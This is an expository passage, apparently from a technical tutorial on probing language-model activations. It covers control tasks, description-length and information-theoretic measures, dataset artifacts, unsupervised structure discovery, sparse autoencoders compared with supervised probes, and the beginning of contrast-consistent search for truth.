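*Conditional probing* tests that suggestion by training two probes. One is trained on a word's input-layer vector, which doesn't depend on context, joined to the word's activation at a deeper layer. The other is trained on the same input vector joined to zeros. The difference between their scores is what the deeper layer adds to word identity. Simply subtracting the score of an input-layer probe from the score of a deeper-layer probe can hide this contribution. If word identity settles the tag for 90 tokens out of 100, and the deeper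 layer settles it only for the other 10, the subtraction gives the deeper layer a negative score even though it adds information about those 10 tokens.

Simple subtraction gave ELMo's first LSTM layer 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the input layer, and the second layer 0.16. The joint probe gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap between them. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. The joint probe showed that the part available from the input layer fades, while the part that depends on context lasts much deeper into the network.

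Accuracy on a control task's random labels depends on the activations as well as the probe, because words are easier to identify from some activations than from others. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the same linear probe scored 75.7 per cent on the random tags with an untrained network, 71.2 with ELMo's first LSTM layer and 65.2 with its second. One weakness of control tasks is therefore the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for this accuracy.

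*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a related problem with a probe that obtains labels by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributed the contradiction to the same assumption.

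### Counting what the probe had to learn

Reducing a probe's size or training data makes the contrast with random labels clearer, but the researcher has to choose how far to reduce them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes the difficulty of learning the labels in the probe's score. In its setup, Alice has activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

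Without a probe, Alice needs log₂ K bits to send Bob one of K possible labels. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code needs only −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when p is close to 1. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so a fair total has to include the bits needed to give him one.

The online code does this without sending the weights. Alice sends the first t₁ labels at full price. Both then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses the probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until they reach the last label. If pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the total length in bits is

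L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | hⱼ)

where i runs over the blocks after the first, and j runs over the examples in each block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁.

Take 1,000 labels from four classes. Each costs log₂ 4 = 2 bits without a probe, so the whole set costs 2,000 bits. With a probe that learns quickly, the costs might be:

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has learned from | Average bits per label | Cost in bits |
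|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 2.00 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.60 | 60 |
| 201–500 | 200 | 0.40 | 120 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 120 |
| All | | 0.50 | 500 |

The probe compresses the labels by a factor of four. At an average of 0.24 bits, it typically gives the correct label a probability of about 0.85.

Now suppose the labels are arbitrary and the probe has to memorise them. It might need 1.8 bits per label in the second block and 1.2 in the third, but still reach 0.24 in the last. The total is then 200 + 180 + 360 + 120 = 860 bits. Both probes end with the same score, but the second has a longer code because it needed more examples to predict that well.

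Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly. A weight that needs little precision takes few bits to send, so fitting the probe to minimise the total length removes units it doesn't need. On ELMo's first LSTM layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random tags. Hewitt and Liang had to search by hand for a suitable size, whereas this method finds one during fitting.

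The clearest case for description length comes from ELMo's input layer. The probe there was 96.3 per cent accurate on the random tags and 93.7 per cent on the real ones, which would give a negative selectivity. But the online code took 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. On the first LSTM layer, it took 515,000 bits for the random tags and 96,000 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs on the input layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

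The method also distinguishes trained models from untrained ones. In a second set of experiments, probes labelled phrases with 86.4 per cent accuracy from ELMo's first LSTM layer and 77.6 per cent from the same layer with random weights. The code was 570,000 bits long for the trained layer and 1,081,000 bits for the random one. For part-of-speech tags, the accuracies were closer, at 97.8 and 95.7 per cent, but the code was still about 50 per cent longer for the random weights.

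*Conditional probing* points out that a researcher who measures description length still has to pick a family of probes, and that penalizing complexity has much the same effect as choosing a smaller family. In Voita and Titov's results, the choice of probe affected description length less than it affected accuracy, at least for the designs they tried.

### The case for the most powerful probe

Control tasks and description length both count a probe's complexity against it. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this is a mistake if the aim is to measure how much information the activations contain. A probe's expected cross-entropy has two parts:

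cross-entropy = H(T|R) + estimation error

A probe's cross-entropy loss is the sum of two parts. The first is the uncertainty about the tag that remains once the activation is known. The second, which is never negative, measures the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. A better probe reduces only the second part, so it always gives a closer estimate of the information the activation holds about the tag. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. "The representation encodes the property" and "the probe learned the task" are then compatible explanations, because a probe can learn to predict held-out tags from activations only if the activations contain the information.

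Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has one fixed tag, so the task removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. The best strategy is to memorise each word's tag from training and guess the most frequent tag for new words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, even though people memorise many facts about words.

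The two sides also disagree about the probes' mistakes. Hewitt and Liang found that their probe with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. They suspected it was combining separate clues, the final "s" and the capital letter, into a category that ELMo might not represent. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more complex probe made fewer mistakes overall, so a researcher who relied on the linear probe would misread the activations more often.

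However, if probes can be as powerful as necessary and every token in every sentence has a unique activation, a sentence's activations contain exactly the same information as the sentence itself, as the first section explained using the data processing inequality. A perfect probe could then reveal facts about language, but not what the model had learned.

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, so they introduced control functions. A control function c removes some of the information from an activation, for example by replacing it with a fixed vector for its word. The gain is the information this removes:

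gain = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

The fixed vectors came from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, 0.39 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It did better on grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but the gain never exceeded about 12 per cent of the total uncertainty.

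Some of the estimated gains were negative, such as −0.13 bits for Turkish parts of speech. True gains can't be negative, because removing information can't reduce uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues tried 50 probes for each estimate, but with limited training data even the best one predicted the tags less well from BERT's activations than from fastText's simpler vectors. In practice, the estimates depended on how easily information could be extracted, which the measure was meant to exclude. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this and urged researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

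Control tasks and control functions may differ less than this dispute suggests. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found the two criteria almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments.

### Usable information and inductive bias

*Conditional probing*, of which Hewitt and Liang are both authors, accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion. If mutual information is the same for a sentence and its activations, the authors argue, then mutual information isn't what probing should estimate. They turn instead to the usable information of Xu and colleagues, which the first section described in words. For a family V of probe functions f, the remaining uncertainty is:

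H(V)(Y|R) = lowest expected value of −log₂ f(Y|R), over f in V

Seeing R then provides this much usable information:

I(V)(R→Y) = H(V)(Y) − H(V)(Y|R)

In the first section's example, the property was whether two numbers match. For linear probes, the early layer that holds both numbers has no usable information about this property, because a linear probe can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half. The later layer that holds only their product has one bit of usable information. If the family also includes probes with a hidden layer, both layers have one bit.

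No single probe is best for every purpose. Choosing a family of probes means proposing a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. A high score from a linear probe supports the hypothesis that a weighted sum can recover the property, but the same score from a more powerful probe wouldn't. Usable information also has a practical advantage over mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of usable information approach the true value as the data grow, provided that the family isn't too complex.

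Usable information is defined by the best function in the family, no matter how many examples it takes to find that function. It therefore doesn't distinguish between a rule that a probe learns from 100 examples and one that takes a million. It also doesn't rule out memorisation, since a linear probe that predicts a tag from word identity is using information available to it.

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) again focuses on how hard the task is to learn. It treats a representation and a probe as one system and measures how well the system's inductive bias suits the task. Inductive bias is the tendency to prefer some solutions over others before seeing any data. The measure is Bayesian evidence, which is the probability the system gives to the correct labels, averaged over all the probe settings that were plausible before training.

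To see why this penalises complexity, suppose that a direction in the activations puts ten texts in order, and the last four are positive. A simple probe can only choose a threshold and label every text after it positive, which allows 11 labellings. A flexible probe can produce all 1,024 possible labellings. If each probe's labellings are equally likely in advance, the simple probe gives the correct one a probability of 1/11 and the flexible probe gives it 1/1,024, so the evidence for the simple probe is about 93 times as strong. If the positive and negative texts had alternated, the simple probe couldn't have produced the correct labels, and the evidence would have favoured the flexible one.

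Evidence is closely related to description length. The evidence is the probability of the whole set of labels, which is the product of the probabilities of each label given the ones before it. Its negative logarithm is therefore the length of an online code that retrains after every label. In the example, this length is about 3.5 bits for the simple probe and 10 for the flexible one.

The paper compares representations using the probe with the highest evidence for each one. Across 28 tasks, random vectors never did better than trained representations. FastText did better than BERT on some tasks about word forms, as it had on parts of speech in several of the languages Pimentel and colleagues tested. A linear probe was sufficient for the random vectors, but a nonlinear one was sometimes better for BERT. These results don't support always using a linear probe or always using the most powerful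 probe possible.

The first section separated several questions, and these measures address different ones. Mutual information measures whether the activations contain the property at all. Usable information measures whether a chosen family of functions can read it, and description length and Bayesian evidence measure how much a probe has to learn to do so. Selectivity mainly checks the probe, by showing how well it could do through memorisation. Comparing trained and untrained models shows whether training made the property easier to read, which the first section didn't treat as a separate question. None of these methods can show whether the model uses the property or treats a claim as true, because they all measure stored activations and not what the model does with them.

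### Artifacts in the labelled data

A probe can pass all of these checks and still measure the wrong property. For example, it may detect an annotation artifact, which is a regularity that comes from how people built or labelled the dataset. If the people who write false statements use "never" more often than those who write true ones, a probe can separate the true statements from the false ones by detecting that word. The evaluation-awareness data in the last section had a similar flaw, because only the examples of testing were multiple-choice questions.

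Control tasks don't detect this problem. Suppose a probe reads only whether a prompt is a multiple-choice question. It does well on the real labels, but if a researcher assigns labels to the prompts at random, the format no longer predicts them and the probe does badly, so its selectivity is high. The representation may encode only something that correlates with the target property in that dataset, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they describe high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Description length doesn't detect the problem either, because a consistent artifact is easy to learn and therefore gives a short code.

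Researchers have to examine the data to find artifacts. A simple test is to train a classifier on the text's length or word counts alone and compare its performance with the probe's. A better test is to score the probe on new examples in which the suspected regularity is absent or reversed, such as ordinary requests written as multiple-choice questions.

Splitting the data carefully can also rule out some shortcuts. For some tasks, *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* splits its vocabulary so that no word appears in both the training and test sets, which makes memorised tags useless. This wouldn't help with the multiple-choice prompts, because their format appears in both sets.

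Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), whose work Belinkov describes, trained a model on data in which every example had the same value of a property, so the property couldn't help the model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations. A probe's success, even on a well-designed dataset, therefore doesn't show that the model needed the property.

### Controls for current models

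Researchers still use the original control task for parts of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns a random tag to each distinct word in MasakhaPOS, a set of tagged texts, and relabels the training, validation and test data accordingly. But many probes for current models read properties of whole prompts or reasoning steps. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to design control tasks for properties of whole sentences, since sentences rarely repeat and a probe can't memorise a label for each one.

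One solution is to tie the arbitrary labels to whatever shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with probes for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict which hidden states from a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) will succeed when patched (copied into another run of the model). States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position.

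The paper therefore uses two controls. In the first, all states at a given position get the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by identifying each state's position. In the second, the real labels are shuffled among the states at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate, so a probe can still use position to predict the labels, but it can't learn which individual states succeed. Selectivity is the real probe's AUROC minus the control probe's.

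Selectivity against the second control was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis, and averaged 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. The probes were therefore using some information about individual states beyond their position. The control doesn't identify that information, and testing for another shortcut, such as the difficulty of the problem, would require a separate control.

Probes used only for detection, like those Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, don't need all of these checks. Artifacts still matter, because a detector that relies on one will fail when the traffic changes. But to claim that Gemini itself represents malicious intent, a researcher would also have to show that the probe hadn't learned the distinction from its labels.

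## How to look for linguistic structure without training a labelled classifier

Control tasks and description length help researchers estimate how much a probe has learned from its labels. Other methods try to avoid this learning by looking for structure in the activations without a labelled classifier. Researchers usually still use labels at a later step, and the structure they find often differs from the categories that linguists use.

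### Building a tree from masked words

BERT's training replaced some words in each sentence with a mask symbol, and BERT learned partly by predicting the missing words from the rest. *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used this ability to measure how much each word affects BERT's prediction of every other word.

To find the impact of word j on word i, they mask word i and record the activation at its position, h(i). They then mask word j as well and record the new activation at the same position, h′(i). The impact is the distance between the two:

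f(i, j) = ‖h(i) − h′(i)‖

Take the sentence "Old dogs sleep", and suppose that activations have only two coordinates. With "old" masked, the activation at its position might be (3, 4). Masking "dogs" as well might move it to (0, 0), a distance of 5, while masking "sleep" instead might move it to (3, 2), a distance of 2. Repeating this for every pair of words gives an impact matrix:

| Word to predict | Impact of "old" | Impact of "dogs" | Impact of "sleep" |
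|---|---|---|---|
| old | – | 5 | 2 |
| dogs | 3 | – | 4 |
| sleep | 1 | 4 | – |

A dependency tree links every word except the root to its head, the word it depends on grammatically. With "sleep" as the root, there are three possible trees, and each tree's score is the sum of the heads' impacts on their dependents. If "old" depends on "dogs" and "dogs" on "sleep", the score is 5 + 4 = 9. If both words depend on "sleep", it is 2 + 4 = 6. If "old" depends on "sleep" and "dogs" on "old", it is 2 + 3 = 5. The first tree scores highest, and it is the one a linguist would draw. For longer sentences, Wu and colleagues used the Eisner algorithm, which finds the highest-scoring tree whose links don't cross.

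This method has no probe that could memorise anything, but it does use some labels. Wu and colleagues gave the algorithm the correct root of each sentence, which slightly raises the scores, and gave the same help to the baselines. They also used annotated trees to compare two measures of impact, and kept the distance because it scored better than the change in the correct word's probability. These are the percentages of words for which each method found the correct head:

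| Method | Short newspaper sentences (WSJ10) | Sentences from the PUD treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed masking | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Always choose the next word | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Always choose the previous word | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| Perturbed masking on an untrained BERT | 16.9 | 10.2 |

Training clearly made a difference, but always choosing the next word did nearly as well. That rule also gives the correct tree for "Old dogs sleep". Wu and colleagues concede that the relations they recovered are mostly simple and local. DMV, an older parser that learns without annotated trees, scored 43.2 per cent on short newspaper sentences, but the scores aren't directly comparable because DMV used different annotation conventions and was given part-of-speech tags instead of roots. spaCy, a parser trained on annotated trees, has a reported score of 94.5 per cent on English newspaper text.

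Wu and colleagues also used the matrix to divide sentences into nested phrases. They scored the phrases by F1, which combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases found. Perturbed masking scored 42.1. A rule that always splits off the first word scored 39.8, and the best layer of ON-LSTM, a network designed to find phrases, scored 49.4. Perturbed masking found 51.9 per cent of subordinate clauses, while that ON-LSTM layer found 15.4 per cent and the first-word rule found 68.8 per cent.

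Some of perturbed masking's disagreements with the annotated trees are defensible. In "It closed on Sunday", the method made "on" the head of "on Sunday", whereas the annotators chose "Sunday". At least one other annotation scheme also makes "on" the head. When Wu and colleagues ignored the direction of the links, the method's lead over the next-word rule on PUD grew from 6.7 points to 12.2.

"Perturbed Masking" concludes that BERT has a "natural" syntax of its own, and tests whether this syntax is useful by giving the trees to a classifier that judges the sentiment of reviews. On restaurant reviews, the classifier was 81.21 per cent accurate with BERT's trees, 80.98 with spaCy's, and 81.12 with only the distances between words and no tree. On laptop reviews, the figures were 75.99, 76.08 and 75.23, in the same order. These differences are too small to establish that BERT has an alternative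 syntax.

Reviewers of Wu and colleagues' paper found its parsing scores underwhelming. They replied that the scores are only a lower bound, because BERT's syntax may not match one designed by humans. That is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from a low score whether BERT uses a different syntax or the method failed to find the usual one. The Eisner algorithm returns a tree for any matrix, even one that reflects only which words tend to occur together.

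### Clustering the activations

Clustering doesn't assume that the structure is a tree. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, collected activations for about 210,000 words in news sentences. Their algorithm starts with each activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that adds least to the variance within clusters. They stopped at 1,000 clusters, a number they chose by trial because two standard selection methods gave unreliable results.

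The clustering uses no labels, but people have to interpret the clusters. Three annotators examined 279 clusters of words from BERT's last layer, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 of the clusters (87.1 per cent) meaningful. They gave the clusters 174 different labels, of which 152 concerned meaning. One cluster contained decimals used as percentages and another decimals used for sums of money, a distinction that part-of-speech tags don't make. A third grouped "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" with words for mothers and aunts, which suggests that BERT had learned a gender stereotype.

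"Meaningful" is a lenient standard here. A cluster qualifies if its words share any recognisable relation in spelling, grammar or meaning, and people are good at finding such relations. It would help to know how many clusters the same annotators would accept from an untrained model.

Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing categories, counting a match when at least 90 per cent of a cluster's words had the same tag. Part-of-speech tags matched 30 per cent of the clusters, capitalisation matched 23 per cent, and no other set of categories matched more than 10 per cent. When they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broader ones, the share rose to 50 per cent, so the first figure was low partly because linguists' original tags divide words so finely. For example, a cluster of singular and plural nouns matches neither fine tag but does match the broader tag for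 nouns.

This comparison relied heavily on labels, because Dalvi and colleagues obtained the part-of-speech tags from a BERT-based classifier they had trained on annotated text. They also trained a logistic regression classifier to assign new words to the clusters they had named. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reuses the clustering method but adds an activation for each whole sentence, so a cluster can contain words, sentences or both.

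### Finding fine categories from coarse labels

Clustering tends to find whatever varies most in the activations, often the identity of the word. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, gave a probe coarse labels to direct the search towards a chosen subject, then examined the finer categories it formed. For example, they labelled phrases only as named entities or not, and checked whether the probe separated people from dates.

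Their method, latent subclass learning, gives the probe 32 unnamed classes that all mean "yes", and a single "no" class with a fixed score of 0. If s(i) is the score of class i for a phrase, then

P(yes) = Σᵢ exp(s(i)) / (1 + Σᵢ exp(s(i)))

This is the softmax probe from the second section with the probabilities of all the "yes" classes added together. Suppose three such classes have scores of 2, −1 and −1. Their exponentials add up to about 8.1, so P(yes) is 8.1/9.1, or 0.89. The first class contributes 91 per cent of that, so the phrase belongs to the first class. Training on the labels raises P(yes) for named entities, but doesn't favour any particular "yes" class.

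The probe could put every entity in one class. To prevent this, Michael and colleagues added two penalties, one for using few classes and one for being unsure which class an entity belongs to. With BERT, the penalties raised the effective number of classes from 2.85 to 7.00, compared with 9.71 for the annotators' categories. They also lowered the probe's accuracy on the coarse labels from 96 to 88 per cent.

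Michael and colleagues then compared the classes with the annotators' categories. They scored each category from 0 to 1, with a high score if its members fell into few classes and those classes contained few other categories. The category of people scored 0.81 with ELMo and 0.48 with BERT. Dates scored 0.38 with ELMo and 0.70 with BERT. Laws and languages scored almost zero with both. With both models, the probe also separated numbers up to about seven from larger ones, a distinction the annotators hadn't made.

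The comparison was harder to interpret for semantic roles, which record who did what to whom. The annotators' scheme has a broad label for the argument that usually comes before the verb, such as "the dog" in "the dog barked". In BERT's classes, this label had a precision of 0.52 but a recall of only 0.17, so the probe had split it into many smaller groups. Michael and colleagues find this plausible because the label's meaning depends on the verb. The overall score doesn't reveal this split. BERT scored 0.24 on semantic roles, slightly below the 0.26 for its context-free word vectors, even though the classes from those vectors contained almost no information about the roles.

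Latent subclass learning still trains a probe with a hidden layer, and Michael and colleagues used the fine labels to set the strength of the penalties. But the coarse labels don't distinguish people from dates, so if the probe separates them, that is good evidence the difference is prominent in the activations. We learn much less if it doesn't, and Michael and colleagues describe the test as having high specificity but low power. A supervised probe trained on the fine labels agreed with the annotators much better, scoring 0.87 on named entities versus about 0.5 for latent subclass learning.

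### Keeping the labels without a separate classifier

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, were more concerned about the classifier than the labels. On one task, the same classifier's accuracy varied by as much as 8 per cent between training runs. Their method starts with each labelled activation in its own cluster and merges the nearest clusters that have the same label. It rejects a merger if the new cluster's convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains all its points) would overlap a cluster with another label.

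If the algorithm ends with one cluster per label, a linear classifier can fit the training data. On a task with 17 part-of-speech tags, the algorithm produced 17 clusters for ELMo, two sizes of BERT and the smaller RoBERTa. It produced 1,487 for the larger RoBERTa, even though a linear classifier using that model's representations fitted 99.97 per cent of the training examples. A few hard-to-separate examples can therefore greatly change the number of clusters.

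The distances between DirectProbe's clusters indicate which labels a classifier will confuse. In a task about relations between nouns, 20 of the 45 pairs of labels fell in the lowest third of the range of distances, and these pairs accounted for 93.2 per cent of the best classifier's mistakes. However, DirectProbe still uses linear classifiers. It checks whether two clusters overlap by looking for a weighted sum that separates them, and it measures the gap between them by fitting a linear support vector machine. It also needs every training label, so it can describe how the activations arrange known categories but can't discover new ones.

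*Probing via Prompting* uses labels too, but the language model itself does the classifying. To label "Disney" as an organisation, GPT-2 reads the sentence, a separator and the word "Disney", and predicts one of several new symbols that stand for the labels. Written instructions worked poorly, so the method puts up to 200 trainable vectors before the text and fits them to labelled examples. GPT-2's own weights stay frozen.

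This method labelled named entities with 93.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.4 per cent for a conventional probe with a hidden layer. On a GPT-2 with random weights, it scored 15.9 per cent, the same as always giving the most common label, while the conventional probe scored 35.9 per cent. The paper takes this as a sign that the trainable vectors learn little by themselves, though it acknowledges that they could still learn part of the task. The vectors also change the activations that GPT-2 computes, so a high score shows that GPT-2 can do the task with some help, but not that the property was already easy to read in its ordinary activations.

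### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features from a model's activations. It relies on the fact that a single text usually involves only a few concepts, while many texts together may involve thousands (Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Position*, 2025).

The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder converts an activation h into a long list of feature values z, most of them zero. The decoder has a direction d(i) for each feature, and adds these directions together in proportion to their values, plus a constant vector b, to reconstruct the activation:

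ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢ d(i)

Training adjusts both parts to make the reconstruction accurate while using few features. One common loss is

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

where λ sets the penalty for using features. Another version has no penalty and simply keeps the K largest values for each activation.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4), b is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can reconstruct the activation exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The first option uses two features and has a penalty of 7λ, while the second uses one and has a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours a dictionary that includes (0.6, 0.8) if many activations lie along that direction.

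These steps need no labels, but they produce a list of numbered features without names. To name a feature, researchers usually show a language model texts on which it has a high value and texts on which it has a low value, and ask what the first group has in common. They can test the proposed name by having a language model mark new texts for that concept and comparing the marks with the feature's values. A researcher who wants the feature for a particular concept needs labelled examples to find it among thousands.

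A feature's value can be zero even when its concept is present. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two reasons. Several features may split a concept between them, or a specialised feature may absorb a broader one. For example, a feature for "Paris" might also carry the information that the word is a noun, leaving the general noun feature at zero.

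### Sparse autoencoders against supervised probes

If the features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses them should need less labelled data than one that uses raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They took the last token's activation from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and converted it using published autoencoders with up to a million features.

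For each task, they averaged every feature's value over the positive training examples and over the negative ones. They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences between the two averages and trained a logistic regression probe on them. They therefore used the labels both to select the features and to fit the probe. The competing methods used the raw activations and included ordinary logistic regression and small neural networks.

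Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data and then recorded its test AUROC, so that the test results could not influence the choice. They did this with and without autoencoder probes as candidates. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes lowered the average AUROC slightly. Including them also brought no average gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. When they flipped some of the training labels or changed the kind of text in the test set, they compared the autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

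A feature's description can mislead. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected that phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Another feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

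An earlier experiment at Anthropic had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes. It used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, the share on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the competing probes were still reading only the last token. The researchers then added a competing probe that learned how to weight all the tokens, and allowed both sides to choose between the last token and the whole text. The autoencoder probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent.

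The autoencoder's features did reveal some problems in the data. The best feature for distinguishing human from ChatGPT text responded mainly to punctuation, which led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often. Another feature flagged many ungrammatical sentences that a standard dataset had labelled grammatical. Logistic regression could expose both problems too, but the researchers acknowledge that an autoencoder can separate several features where an ordinary probe gives only one.

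Peng and colleagues replied that these experiments tested the wrong use of autoencoders. In their view, autoencoders may be worse at detecting concepts a researcher has already specified, but they are good at finding concepts nobody thought to specify. For example, a researcher can search an autoencoder's features for ones that predict which headlines attract clicks. A supervised probe can't find these features, because the researcher has to choose in advance which property it detects. The search still needs data on clicks, and someone has to name the features it finds.

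They also argue that supervised probes have an advantage because an autoencoder's reconstruction loses information. This can't be the whole explanation, because processing can lose some information and still make the rest easier to use, as the first section showed. Kantamneni and colleagues were looking for that benefit. They suggested that even the model's true features might give a probe only a slight advantage, and proposed testing this where the true features are known.

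*SynthSAEBench* (2026) built artificial activations from known features. Logistic regression probes trained on labels for the 4,096 most frequent features reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. The paper concludes that the gap reflects a limitation of current autoencoders, not noise in the tests on language models. But the probes learned from two million activations, so this experiment doesn't show how well probes would do with few labels.

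Newer designs haven't closed the gap on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports clear gains over older autoencoders on SAEBench, another set of tests, but only marginal ones on those tasks. A study by Gallifant and others favoured autoencoders, but it compared them with probes that read only the last token, so a stronger baseline might explain part of the disagreement. The studies also differed in other ways, and Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that nobody can attribute the whole difference to the baseline without matching the models, data and classifiers.

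### Whether these methods are more direct

Dalvi and colleagues say that clustering takes the model's perspective because it doesn't start from human categories. This helps when those categories fit poorly. Percentages and sums of money formed separate clusters, but both matched the part-of-speech tag for cardinal numbers, so the tags alone would not have shown the difference. Another cluster, made up of compound words, matched none of the existing categories and would have counted as a failure if judged only by them, although people could see what its words had in common.

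Methods that don't use labels still depend on the researcher's assumptions, so some of the structure they find may come from the method rather than the model. Dalvi and colleagues set the number of clusters to 1,000, and Michael and colleagues' penalties push the probe to use many classes. An autoencoder is trained to find directions that it can combine sparsely, whether or not the model represents concepts that way.

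*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with ones in which part was kept fixed at random values during training. On average, a probe using the single best feature was 76.6 per cent accurate with a fully trained autoencoder, 71.3 with a random encoder and 70.9 with random decoder directions. With thousands of features to choose from, a search using labels can often find a useful one even if the autoencoder hasn't learned a good dictionary. When the probe could use five features, the gap was wider, at 87.4 per cent for the trained autoencoder and 79.8 for the random encoder.

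Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar check on the language model itself, which compares autoencoders trained on a model with random weights to those trained on a trained model. In several settings, the two received similar overall interpretability scores, so a feature that people can interpret isn't necessarily something the model learned. They recommend testing a feature's description on new examples, including some that lack the property but resemble those that have it. They also note that finding the same feature in several training runs doesn't confirm its meaning.

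Michael and colleagues' coarse labels suggest that narrowing the search before looking for structure can also make it more reliable. Methods that look for truth without labels narrow the search by comparing activations within contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the answer they give.

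## How to train an unsupervised probe for truth

If people can't tell when a model's answer is wrong, their labels will contain mistakes, and a supervised probe trained on those labels may learn the mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth in the model's activations without using labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

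### From a question to a contrast pair

The researcher takes a question with two possible answers and writes it out once with each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Only one of these is true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The answers can be any two that exclude each other. For film reviews, Burns and colleagues asked whether the sentiment was positive or negative, and used those two words as the answers.

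Some of their datasets did use labels at this step. Each news article in one set had four possible topics, so the researchers offered the correct topic and a randomly chosen wrong one. They needed the label to make sure one of the two answers was right.

The researcher saves the frozen model's last-token activation for each text, as with a supervised probe. Let h⁺ be the activation for the version ending in "Yes", and h⁻ the one for the version ending in "No".

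### What subtracting the means removes

These activations differ because the texts end in different words and because only one text is true. The ending usually has the larger effect, so a probe could give confident and opposite answers just by detecting the word "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues averaged all the "Yes" activations and subtracted that average, μ⁺, from each one. They did the same for the "No" activations, using their average, μ⁻.

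Suppose that activations have two coordinates, one for the last word and one for truth:

| Text | Activation | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are snakes mammals? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are snakes mammals? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

The averages are (5, 0) and (−5, 0), so subtracting them removes the effect of the last word and leaves only truth.

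This works because "Yes" is correct for half of the questions. If "Yes" were always correct, the averages would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and subtracting them would remove truth as well. If "Yes" were correct for three of every four questions, the gap between true and false would shrink from 2 to 1 for those questions, so noise in the activations could more easily reverse it.

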